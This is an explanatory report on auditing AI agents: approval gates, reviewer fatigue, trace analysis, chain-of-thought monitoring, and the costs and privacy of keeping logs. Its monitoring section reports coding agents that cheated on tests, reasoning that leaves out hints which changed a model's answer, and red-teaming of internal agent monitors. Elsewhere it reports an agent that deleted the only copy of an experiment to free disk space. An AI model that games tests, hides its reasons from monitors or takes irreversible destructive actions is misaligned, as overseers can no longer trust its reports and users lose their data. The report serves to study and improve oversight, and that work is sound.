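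The gate may be responsible for only part of the improvement in those tests. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also added a sentence to the gated agents' prompt, but not to the prompt of agents with only a written rule, telling them to proceed if the user had already confirmed an action. GPT-4o did badly on safe tasks under the written rule because it kept asking for confirmation again, so the extra sentence could explain much of its recovery with the gate.

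The method also takes work to set up, because someone has to decide which fields, confirmations and approvals each tool requires. This is manageable for a payroll agent but hard for a company with hundreds of tools. If managers usually approve things in conversation, the harness may find no record of a valid approval.

### When the person approves by habit

All these designs assume that the person who receives the case will review it properly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this assumption with 1,053 professional testers, hired for a coding study without being told its purpose. Partway through each session, the company replaced one of the usual permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

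Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in that study. The testers' own projects weren't at risk, and people may be more careful when their own files are, though ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

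Evidence from real projects points the same way but is less conclusive. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. But the agents may have improved, in which case more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable.

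Sending more actions for review can let more dangerous ones through if the reviewer is overloaded. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases and becomes less reliable with each one after. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the guard sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it, so the best share to send could be quite different with real people.

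Expertise makes people less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but doesn't eliminate the risk. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably prevent this.

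Some clinical studies are more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists, found no detectable sign in the doctors' notes that they had simply adopted its assessments. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and nearly always edited the ones they sent. The clinicians in these studies had to write their own notes or send messages in their own name, which may demand more attention than clicking "approve".

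### Making the handover worth its cost

The release rule can take the reviewer's reliability into account. Let `k` be the share of errors the reviewer catches. A handover then costs `C` plus the loss from the errors that still get through, `p × (1 − k) × L`. Releasing without review is cheaper when:

`p × k × L < C`, which is the same as `p < C / (k × L)`

With a perfect reviewer, the threshold for a $10,000 error is still 0.2%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the threshold rises to about 1.5%, because each $20 review is less likely to prevent an error. A clinic should improve the review or add a check in ordinary code rather than release riskier medication orders. If neither fix works, it shouldn't offer the service.

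An operator can measure `k` as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a harmless test case that a careful reviewer would reject. *Habituation at the Gate* also recommends rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals from a single reviewer. Neither step helps much if the reviewer still receives hundreds of trivial requests a day.

Most products that ask for approval ask for it on every command or call, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), although the coding agent Devin asks people to approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them and only 3% of individual requests. Some of that gap must come from taste, since people can dislike a plan that isn't dangerous, but the gap still suggests that they read plans.

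The content of the approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

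Dr Lee would have little reason to look further if the system showed only a request to approve clarithromycin for Mrs Hale. A useful handover would show that the checker had tested two of her three medicines but hadn't recognised Zocor, and that someone must check Zocor before she takes the antibiotic. It could provide a field for Zocor's generic name instead of an "approve" button.

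## What do full traces and written reasoning reveal?

Dr Lee can learn from a handover that nobody has checked Zocor only if a person or program has found the step where the run went wrong. That step may come long before the problem shows. A full trace records what each model and tool received and returned, so an investigator can work back to that step. Some traces also include written reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers or acts. This text can be incomplete or wrong about what the model did, even though it reads like an explanation.

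### Working back to the decisive error

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, define the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In their example, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. It answered five, but the correct number was six. An investigator can trace the mistake backwards:

1. Step 19 gave the answer, but only repeated a count from earlier in the run.
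2. At step 16, an agent compared the rankings. It left *Demon Slayer* out of one top ten and included *Wonder Woman 1984*.
3. At step 12, another agent had retrieved that ranking, which correctly had *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it.

The decisive error is therefore step 16. If the retrieved ranking had been wrong, it would have been step 12.

Some runs contain more than one mistake that an annotator could choose as the cause of the failure. In Mrs Hale's case, the harness left passage C out of the prompt and later left Zocor out of the interaction check. Correcting the first mistake might have prevented the wrong answer, and correcting the second probably would have. The clinic should fix both, whichever one an annotator would choose.

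Reading full traces is slow. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators took 20 to 24 minutes per failed run on average, or 62.5 hours for 170 runs. Zhang and Agrawala (2026) report in *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* that a single session with a coding agent can produce a log of more than ten thousand lines. Their software first shows an overview with one line per tool call, and each line points to the exact place in the full log. Its search results also show whether a word came from a tool call (something the agent tried to do) or from a tool's output. A model that analysed traces in this form used 46 to 66% fewer tokens than one that read the raw logs, and the lessons it wrote helped other agents slightly more.

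The first mistake matters because later ones often follow from it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs in coding, computer use and science. In the coding runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Invalid commands were common, but most resulted from an earlier false belief or bad plan. An engineer who fixes the first visible error may therefore leave its cause in place.

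### How programs search a trace

The simplest method is to give a model the whole trace and ask which step was decisive. More elaborate methods first collect evidence for the model to use.

Deng and colleagues' program links each step to the later steps that used its output. It then marks suspicious steps, follows the links in both directions and prompts a model to identify the correction that would have made the run succeed. For long traces, the model receives one segment in full and summaries of the others.

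Barke and colleagues' program turns tool descriptions, company policies and earlier results into checks. In one run, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, so the program wrote a check that counted the options in the tool's output. The program lists each failed check with its evidence, and a model uses the list to pick the first failure that the agent never recovered from.

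A failed check can still point to the wrong step. In another run, an agent based its plan on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. A safety filter did block the agent much later, at step 51, and the program attributed the failure to that block even though the run had already gone wrong.

The table shows how often the different methods found the right step.

| Annotated traces | One model reads the whole trace | Best result with a more elaborate method |
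|---|---|---|
| Who&When: 184 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents | 14.7–17.9% | 52.7% |
| AgentRx: customer service | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| AgentRx: web and file tasks | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| AgentRx: cloud-service incidents | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| TRAIL: research tasks | 29.2% | 82.3% |
| TRAIL: coding tasks | 7.0% | 86.0% |

The Who&When results come from Deng and colleagues in October 2026. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, reported accuracy was 25.5% on one part and 8.8% on the other. The AgentRx results come from Barke and colleagues, who used GPT-5. The incident runs were much easier because they had a median of three steps.

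The TRAIL results come from *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, by Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation company Deepchecks. GPT-5.4 did far better when their software had it judge each span separately. But unlike the other figures in the table, these figures give the share of flagged spans that human annotators had also marked, so errors that the software missed don't lower the score.

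The best published methods for finding the mistake in a run still often choose the wrong step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) raised average accuracy from 25.7% to 34.1% on a mixed set of tasks. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, and the best scores were 26.8% for coding and 32.3% for computer use. Models were better at finding the approximate location. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of failed coding runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. An engineer can use an approximate location to decide where to start reading.

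The same models were also unreliable at detecting that a run had failed, which is easier than locating the error. About two in five of the coding runs that GPT-5.5 flagged as failures were correct, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures. Scout, a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained for the task, located mistakes better than the large models. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task in a terminal benchmark, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt.

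### When a high score means little

A program can sometimes score well at locating an agent's failure without reading the trace. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always blaming the last step was correct 67 to 96% of the time on their data. Most of their failed agents had given up before finishing, and the labeling convention placed the failure at the point where they gave up.

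Naagarajan and Streif also replayed each failed run to look for an action that made success impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had one. On those, always naming the last step did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the run's content. The methods they tested did no better than such a rule on runs where the agent gave up, although several published systems still clearly beat it on other data.

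This problem affects some benchmarks more than others. In Rahman and colleagues' data, first mistakes are spread widely across the runs. But about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, because the failure built up gradually. A program that must always pick one step will pick one for these runs too, so it should be able to return "no single cause".

### Damage in successful runs

Full traces can also expose harm in runs that achieved their goal. In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build then succeeded, and the benchmark counted the task as solved.

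The audit found 65 unsafe actions, none of which was necessary for the task and 75% of which were irreversible. A search for suspicious commands missed 77% of them. Language models made the final judgements and disagreed most on this part of the study, so the exact count is uncertain. The result is still a good reason to review some successful runs, especially those where an agent could delete or overwrite data.

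### Testing a log with planted faults

A reader can't find a cause that the log doesn't contain. Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey of agent logs that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. A team can test its own log by planting a fault and asking someone who doesn't know about it to find the cause.

Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool for the first part of such a test:

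1. A developer marks the points where agents exchange messages, call tools or call models.
2. The tool records a normal run.
3. The developer chooses a fault, such as a lost message, a timeout or a malformed tool result.
4. The tool repeats the task with the fault and records it in the same format, so that the developer can compare the two traces.

The tool labels the planted fault in the trace, so the developer has to remove the label before giving the trace to an investigator. The tool doesn't look for causes itself.

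Seyedghorban and colleagues have tested only delays so far. In ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, delaying one model call by a second lengthened the run by a mean of 48 seconds and a median of 14. The gap suggests that a few very slow runs raised the mean. Models also vary from run to run, so a developer needs several runs without the fault to tell which differences it caused.

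*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested which parts of a log are needed to find a cause. In its tasks, a system must update a specific record, but a planted fault makes one component choose a valid reference to a different record. Every later component follows that reference correctly, so the system updates the wrong record and only a final check detects the mistake.

Five models searched different versions of the same logs for the cause of failures. With the full log, they found the step where the fault began in 33.8 to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. With only metadata or generic OpenTelemetry fields, they detected nearly every failure but found the step where the fault began in at most 0.5% of cases.

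When Zhu and Pu removed only the record of what each component had chosen, no model found the fault's origin in any case. The experiment's design partly explains this, because each faulty run was paired with another in which the fault began elsewhere, and without the choices the two logs were identical. The result doesn't show how often diagnosing real faults depends on that information. The generic version also used a cautious selection of OpenTelemetry fields, and a developer who turns on the optional content would record more.

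Even so, the clinic would have the same problem with OpenTelemetry's default settings, and no final check would signal that anything was wrong.

Zhu and Pu also gave the models logs that fitted two causes equally well. Asking them to name a cause only if the evidence supported it reduced unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three models. The other two still named a cause every time.

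A complete log may not reveal a fault if the reader doesn't know what should have happened. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten types of fault in five applications. The best model they tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the fault type in 24.8% of the 250 faulty runs, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Models almost never noticed a bypassed guardrail, because the trace showed an ordinary "pass" for a request the application should have blocked.

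Giving the models a normal run of the same task helped them detect some faults. It raised the detection rate for oversized inputs by up to 55 points, but it did not solve the problem of detecting bypassed guardrails.

### What providers return

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, might explain a choice that the rest of the trace doesn't. But customers often don't receive the full text, even though they pay for the hidden tokens. In late 2025, OpenAI and Google offered developers a summary of a model's reasoning on request. Anthropic returned a summary for its Claude 4 models but had returned the full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

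These policies can change with each new model, so the harness should record whether it saved the full reasoning, a summary or nothing. A summary may omit a hint or doubt that the full reasoning mentioned.

A company that runs an open model on its own computers can keep everything, but it has to save the reasoning as the model produces it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) note in *Computation, Not Memory* that the standard chat formats for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning from later prompts. A trace that saved only prompts and final replies would lose that reasoning.

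### The case for keeping written reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, March 2025) studied coding agents that had learned to cheat on their tests, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. GPT-4o, used as a monitor, caught 60% of this cheating when it was given only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when it was also given the reasoning. An agent sometimes wrote openly that it planned to get around the tests, while the resulting code could look like an ordinary change.

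Guan and colleagues (December 2025) extended the comparison in *Monitoring Monitorability*, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. As Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, explain, these were of three kinds:

- **Interventions.** The researchers add something to the prompt or environment, such as a hint, and test whether a monitor can detect its influence.
- **Processes.** The model gives a correct answer, and the monitor looks for evidence of a valid way to reach it.
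- **Outcomes.** The researchers identify behaviour such as cheating from the model's actions, and test whether the monitor can detect it.

Monitors that saw the reasoning generally did much better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. To make reasoning more informative, Fu and colleagues later trained models to describe how added information, hints or pressure affected them. All three of their training methods generally improved the monitors' scores.

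Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment helps explain why a model's reasoning can predict its actions. Two small models had to move files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, they received a message that a file's lock had changed, without its new state, so they had to work that out from the history. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it didn't reason, and in 1.4 to 2.3% when it did.

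The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning with text it had written for a history in which one lock was different. The model acted on the replacement text, even though that text contradicted the real history. Filler of the same length didn't give the benefit of real reasoning, so the content mattered. This is good evidence that the written text influenced the action, but only for two small models and one simple task.

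Written reasoning can also help investigators reconstruct incidents that involve many agents. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of the raw reasoning of a large group of agents. METR reported that agents had recruited others into risky experiments.

OpenAI runs a system to monitor its internal agents. In October 2026, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs when METR began testing. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

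### The case against trusting it

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that changed its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%, so a person who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

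Reasoning can also be wrong when the answer is right. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. In one problem, the model has to use facts about the animals in a salt marsh to calculate how many organs they have in total. The program checks the arithmetic and whether each step uses the right quantities.

On problems like those in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid reasoning, but on the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of these invalid solutions used the wrong quantities but had correct arithmetic and form, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted them.

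In another test, Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the words in a tenth of the sentences in the training examples. Models trained on these examples answered about as accurately as before, although none of their reasoning passed the check. Evidently, reasoning text can help a model reach an answer even when the text isn't a valid argument for that answer.

These models had only 124 million parameters and did one kind of arithmetic, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial models. The researchers also point out that invalid text doesn't prove the model did no useful reasoning internally. But their result shows that a correct answer doesn't establish that the written reasoning beside it is sound.

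### What a detection rate can prove

Another difficulty with hint experiments is that a model might have chosen the hinted answer even without the hint. Fu and colleagues work out what a monitor's detection rate can show given that possibility.

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 80 of 100 runs with the hint and in 20 of 100 without it. The hint must have caused at least 60 of the 80 answers. The monitor finds evidence of the hint's influence in 40 of the 80, a detection rate of 50%. If the hint caused exactly 60, there are two extremes:

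- All 40 detections could be among the 60 answers the hint caused. The monitor then caught 40 of 60, or 67%.
- The monitor could have flagged all 20 answers that the model would have given anyway. It then caught only 20 of the 60, or 33%.

The general formula is:

`(D + R − 1) / R ≤ detection rate for caused answers ≤ D / R`

`D` is the observed detection rate, and `R` is the minimum share of the answers that the hint caused. In the example, `D` is 0.5 and `R` is 60/80, or 0.75. Both limits must lie between 0 and 1. If the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, `R` is 1 and both limits equal `D`.

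The measure Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025 corresponds to the upper limit, so it can make a monitor look better than it is. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, training raised the score based on the upper limit by 12.45 points but lowered the score based on the lower limit by 6.22 points. It is therefore unclear whether the monitor got better at detecting answers caused by the hint. Guan and colleagues published equivalent limits in October 2026.

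### A useful signal or a true account

Written reasoning can help a monitor tell bad runs from good ones even when it leaves out factors that changed the answer and so isn't a true account of why the model acted. Baker and colleagues' results support using it for monitoring, and Chen and colleagues' results show that it can leave out such factors.

Suppose the model that answered Dr Lee had written, "The checker found no interactions, so she can start today." An engineer would then have good reason to inspect the checker first. But the explanation wouldn't prove that the checker's result determined the answer, since the model might have said yes anyway. The engineer could test this by changing the result to report an interaction and rerunning the last model call several times. If the answer stayed the same, the written explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

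Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than reasoning that does, because the model may have left out the important factor. A monitor can stop a payment because of alarming text, but it shouldn't approve one just because the reasoning looks harmless.

### Structured records of reasons

Raw reasoning is also hard to compare across thousands of runs. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose that agents record their reasoning in separate fields at each step. The main fields are intent (why the agent chose the action), observation (what it concluded from the result) and inference (how that changes its plan). The agent also records each version of its plan and gives supporting evidence and a confidence score with its final conclusion.

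In one example, an agent investigates a database that users can't reach. It finds that one server isn't accepting connections, so it abandons its original plan and looks for the cause on that server, which has run out of memory. With structured records, a company could count how often its agents change plans after the first step and how often experts disagree when an agent reports confidence below 0.7.

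Vispute and Kadam argue that software can't reliably recover an agent's reasons for its actions later. Two agents might run the same test on a server, one as part of a routine list and the other because of an error code, and leave identical tool calls. Their raw reasoning might include these reasons, but each model would word them differently or leave them out.

Separate fields make the reasons easier to search but no more truthful, because the agent fills them in itself and may invent a tidy explanation afterwards. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge this and add independent recorders for tool calls, shell commands and file changes. A program compares these records with the agent's own and scores how well they match. This could catch an agent that reports a search in Montreal when the actual request was for Ashburn. The score covers the agent's actions but can't confirm its reasons for them. The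 proposal has had only preliminary use, at Oracle, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

At the clinic, a record for the interaction check might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intent | Check clarithromycin against ramipril, levothyroxine and Zocor |
| Observation | The checker found no interactions |
| Inference | Mrs Hale can start the antibiotic |
| Evidence | Tool call c2 |

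Even without this record, the trace shows that the harness left Zocor out of call c2. The intent field would matter more if the model itself had omitted Zocor from its request, because the requested and executed arguments would then match and only the intent field would show that the check was incomplete.

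## What does full recording cost in money, delay and privacy?

An engineer can find the missing Zocor only if the clinic kept the contents of that run. Nobody knew in advance that the run would matter, so the clinic would have to keep the contents of every run, at least for a while. The disk space is cheap, but checking the records costs far more. The clinic also ends up with a large store of private text that someone could leak, misuse or sell.

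### Storage is the small bill

Suppose an application handles one million runs a day, each the size of Mrs Hale's, with seven spans and 6,250 input tokens. If each span has a kilobyte of metadata and each token takes four bytes, a run produces 7 KB of metadata and 25 KB of prompts, including the retrieved passages. The full search results, tool results and replies add perhaps another 3 KB.

An agent that takes more steps produces much more text. The ten-step run in the section on budgets sent 140,000 input tokens, or 560 KB. The table shows what storing both kinds of run costs if the company keeps everything for 30 days at $0.023 per gigabyte per month, long the list price of Amazon's standard S3 storage in the eastern United States.

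| One million runs a day | Per run | Per day | Held after 30 days | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic run, metadata only | 7 KB | 7 GB | 210 GB | $5 |
| Clinic run, with contents | 35 KB | 35 GB | 1.05 TB | $24 |
| Ten-step run, metadata only | 20 KB | 20 GB | 600 GB | $14 |
| Ten-step run, with contents | 580 KB | 580 GB | 17.4 TB | $400 |
| Ten-step run, each piece of text stored once | 120 KB | 120 GB | 3.6 TB | $83 |

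Compression would reduce all of these figures. The last row shows how much of a long run is repetition. To avoid storing the repeated text, the harness can store each message once and record which messages made up each prompt, but an engineer then has to trust that the reassembled prompt matches the one the model received.

At the $5 per million input tokens assumed earlier, the clinic-sized runs would cost about $31,000 a day in input alone, so the $24 a month for storage is negligible by comparison.

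Monitoring services often add a larger charge, billing for each gigabyte they take in because they index the text for searching. At an assumed $0.50 per gigabyte, the ten-step runs would cost $8,700 a month with contents and $300 with only metadata. That is a good reason to send only the metadata to the monitoring service and keep the contents in ordinary storage.

Amazon also charges for writing files, typically $0.005 per thousand, so one file per run would cost $150 a month, six times as much as storing the clinic's data. Putting thousands of runs in each file avoids this, but the clinic then has to rewrite a whole file to delete one patient's data.

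Checking the contents costs more than any of this. Yu, Zhang and colleagues' claim-by-claim checker costs about one cent per answer, or $10,000 a day for a system that produces a million answers a day. Checking a random 5% would cost $500 a day.

### Which checks make the user wait

Recording needn't slow an application much. The outside recorder AgentSight made Claude Code about 3% slower. Its slowest part is a second model that reads the combined trace, and Zheng and colleagues run that model asynchronously so the agent doesn't wait for it. A harness can also keep the agent from waiting by collecting its own spans in memory and sending them in batches. If the harness crashes, it loses any spans it hasn't sent, which may include the record of the crash.

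For a payment or a medication order, the harness should save the record and wait for confirmation before acting. This usually takes milliseconds. If the harness can't save the record, it should block the action, because an unrecorded payment is hard to investigate. Fixed emergency advice should be exempt, since it has to go out even when the storage is down.

A check that can withhold an answer always delays it. Verifying receipts or running a probe takes a fraction of a second, while a large model that examines every claim can take many seconds. If several checks run at once, the user waits only for the slowest.

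The larger delay often comes from losing streaming, the display of a reply word by word as the model writes it. Suppose a reply takes five seconds to write and its first words normally appear after half a second. If the harness has to check the complete reply before showing it, the user sees nothing for five seconds, even if the check takes only 12 milliseconds. Checking and releasing one sentence at a time shortens the wait, but Dr Lee might read that Mrs Hale can take the drug before the model has written the warning about simvastatin.

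A check that runs after the answer causes no delay and can use a slower, better model. It can still prevent harm if:

`time to detect the error + time to reach someone who can act < time until the harm occurs`

If a judge flags the answer about clarithromycin after 30 seconds, an alert can reach Dr Lee long before Mrs Hale takes the first tablet, but a flag 30 seconds after a Bitcoin transfer comes too late to stop it. A review the next morning may be too late for Mrs Hale but can protect the next patient who takes Zocor.

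Identity, permission and argument checks are fast and often guard irreversible actions, so they should run first. Judging the quality of explanations and looking for the causes of faults can usually wait.

### Sampling at the start or at the end

Many teams keep only a sample of their traces to reduce volume. With head sampling, the software decides at the start of a run whether to keep it, usually at random, and every component follows that decision. This saves money because the other runs aren't collected, but the decision comes before anything has gone wrong. OpenTelemetry lists the details of a model call that should be available for sampling decisions when its span starts, including the provider and the requested model. The finish reason, token counts and reply don't exist yet.

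Suppose the clinic keeps a random 5% of its runs, and a fault affects ten of them. The chance of missing any one of the ten is 95%, so the chance of keeping at least one is:

`1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%`

A fault would have to affect 59 runs for the clinic to have a 95% chance of keeping a trace of at least one. If Mrs Hale's family asks what happened in her run, there is a 95% chance that the clinic has no trace of it.

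A random sample is much better than complaints alone for estimating how common errors are. If staff read 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find 30 wrong, they can estimate an error rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 4%.

With tail sampling, a collector holds all of a run's spans until the run ends, then decides whether to keep them. The decision can be based on the whole run, but the collector needs memory for every run in progress. The ten-step runs in the table produce about 24 GB an hour, so if each lasted an hour, the collector might have to hold up to 24 GB. If an agent waits overnight for a person's approval, the collector may have to decide before the run ends.

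Tail sampling also depends on good rules. A common choice is to keep runs that failed or were slow, which would discard quiet wrong answers such as the one about Mrs Hale. Better rules would also keep a run if:

- a gate rejected something or broke down
- a tool returned an empty result
- the agent changed something it can't reverse
- a detector flagged the answer
- a person took over.

Mrs Hale's run would still not trigger most of these rules. The clinic should therefore add a random sample of the runs that no rule selects. If it samples 5% of them, each sampled run represents 20, so 40 wrong answers in the sample would mean about 800 among all the runs that no rule selected.

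Complaints often arrive days after the collector has discarded the trace. Storage is cheap, so a team could keep the contents of every run for a few weeks before reducing them to a sample. OpenTelemetry supports this with an upload hook, which is code the developer writes to receive the prompt and reply of each model call. The instrumentation should run the hook regardless of the sampling decision. If sampling discards the span, the reference to the stored text is lost too, so the hook should also store the text under the trace identifier.

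### Redaction and hashing

Keeping everything for weeks makes privacy harder to protect. One safeguard is redaction, which means removing private details from a text before storing it. A program might replace "Mrs Hale" with "Patient 417" and delete her date of birth. If it uses the same replacement every time, an investigator can still link the runs that involve her.

OpenTelemetry's hook is a convenient place to remove personal data because it can change messages before the instrumentation records them. The log then differs from what the model received, so it should mark each change. Otherwise an engineer might blame the model for missing a name that was removed only from the log.

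Redaction can remove evidence along with private information. A program told to delete health information would delete the drug name "Zocor". Automatic redaction also misses identifying phrases such as "the mayor's wife", which may reveal who a patient is without including a name or number.

Hashing replaces the text with a fingerprint. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tracing tool can store a SHA-256 hash and a short preview of each message, tool argument and prompt. Equal hashes show that two texts are identical. If Dr Lee printed the assistant's answer, the clinic could hash the printed wording and check it against the hash in the log.

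A hash can't show what a text contained. Suppose the clinic had stored only hashes of the list of medicines the model requested and the list the harness sent. The hashes would differ, so an engineer would know that the harness had changed something, but not whether it had dropped Zocor or just changed a single space.

The engineer might work out the rest by guessing. If they had the original list from the patient's record, they could leave out each medicine in turn, hash the result and look for a match. An intruder can guess too, because a computer can hash the few thousand common drug names in an instant and identify any hash of a single name. A keyed hash such as HMAC prevents this as long as the intruder doesn't have the key. The previews also need protection, because a short extract may contain the patient's name.

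### When engineers can't read the conversations

Redaction and hashing permanently destroy information. A clinic can avoid this loss by keeping the full text in the separate storage that OpenTelemetry recommends and letting only a few people open it. It should record each time someone opens a text and why.

Restricted access costs an investigator time, as Anthropic found when three bugs made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

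- From 5 August, a routing fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English reply.
- Also from 25 August, a compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

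Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late that month, and it released the main fixes between 2 and 12 September. Its privacy controls limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't reported. Anthropic says these limits kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

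Anthropic attributes the delay mainly to causes other than privacy: its tests didn't detect the decline, it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so reading a few bad conversations might not have been enough. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many days the privacy controls added.

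A program can detect some of these faults without a person reading anything. For example, it can count English conversations that contain Thai characters and report only the number. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process and planned tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers. A clinic could likewise give Dr Lee a "report this answer" button that lets an investigator see that run and no others.

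### When stored conversations outlive the company

Access rules last only as long as the organisation that enforces them. Character.AI, which let people hold long conversations with invented characters, stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). After filing for bankruptcy, the company planned to auction its platform, including those chats.

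In November 2026, 42 attorneys general objected to a planned sale of Character.AI's assets, including users' private chats. The sale involved more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). It also covered IP addresses and other metadata. Oregon's attorney general, quoted in Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), pointed out that children had used the app to talk about self-harm and suicide. Under the planned terms, a buyer would not have had to honour users' requests to delete their data. The attorneys general also argued that the company had promised users it would never sell the data, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never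 sell’ data, AGs say* (2026).

Character.AI announced on 2 December that a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) disputes that this is a sale to a data buyer. The chats move with the platform so that users can keep reading them, and the sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. The court was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December.

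These chats were part of the product, and users wanted to keep them, whereas a clinic's traces exist only for investigation. But a full trace contains the same kind of text, and a bankrupt clinic's creditors might also see value in it. If the clinic deletes traces after 30 days, a sale or a break-in would expose at most a month of conversations.

With short retention, investigators lose every run older than the limit, so the limit should be longer than the usual time between a fault and its discovery. Anthropic's first bug began on 5 August and the investigation began late in the month, so a company with 14-day retention would already have deleted the earliest examples. A team can partly solve this by copying reported runs into a separate case file before they are deleted.

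### What EU law requires a company to keep

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, contains the European Union's main rules on AI logs, which apply to high-risk systems. An ordinary support bot usually isn't high-risk, but the Act lists systems that sort emergency patients by urgency as high-risk. Software that advises on a patient's medicines may count as a medical device, which can also make it high-risk.

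Three articles deal with logs:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
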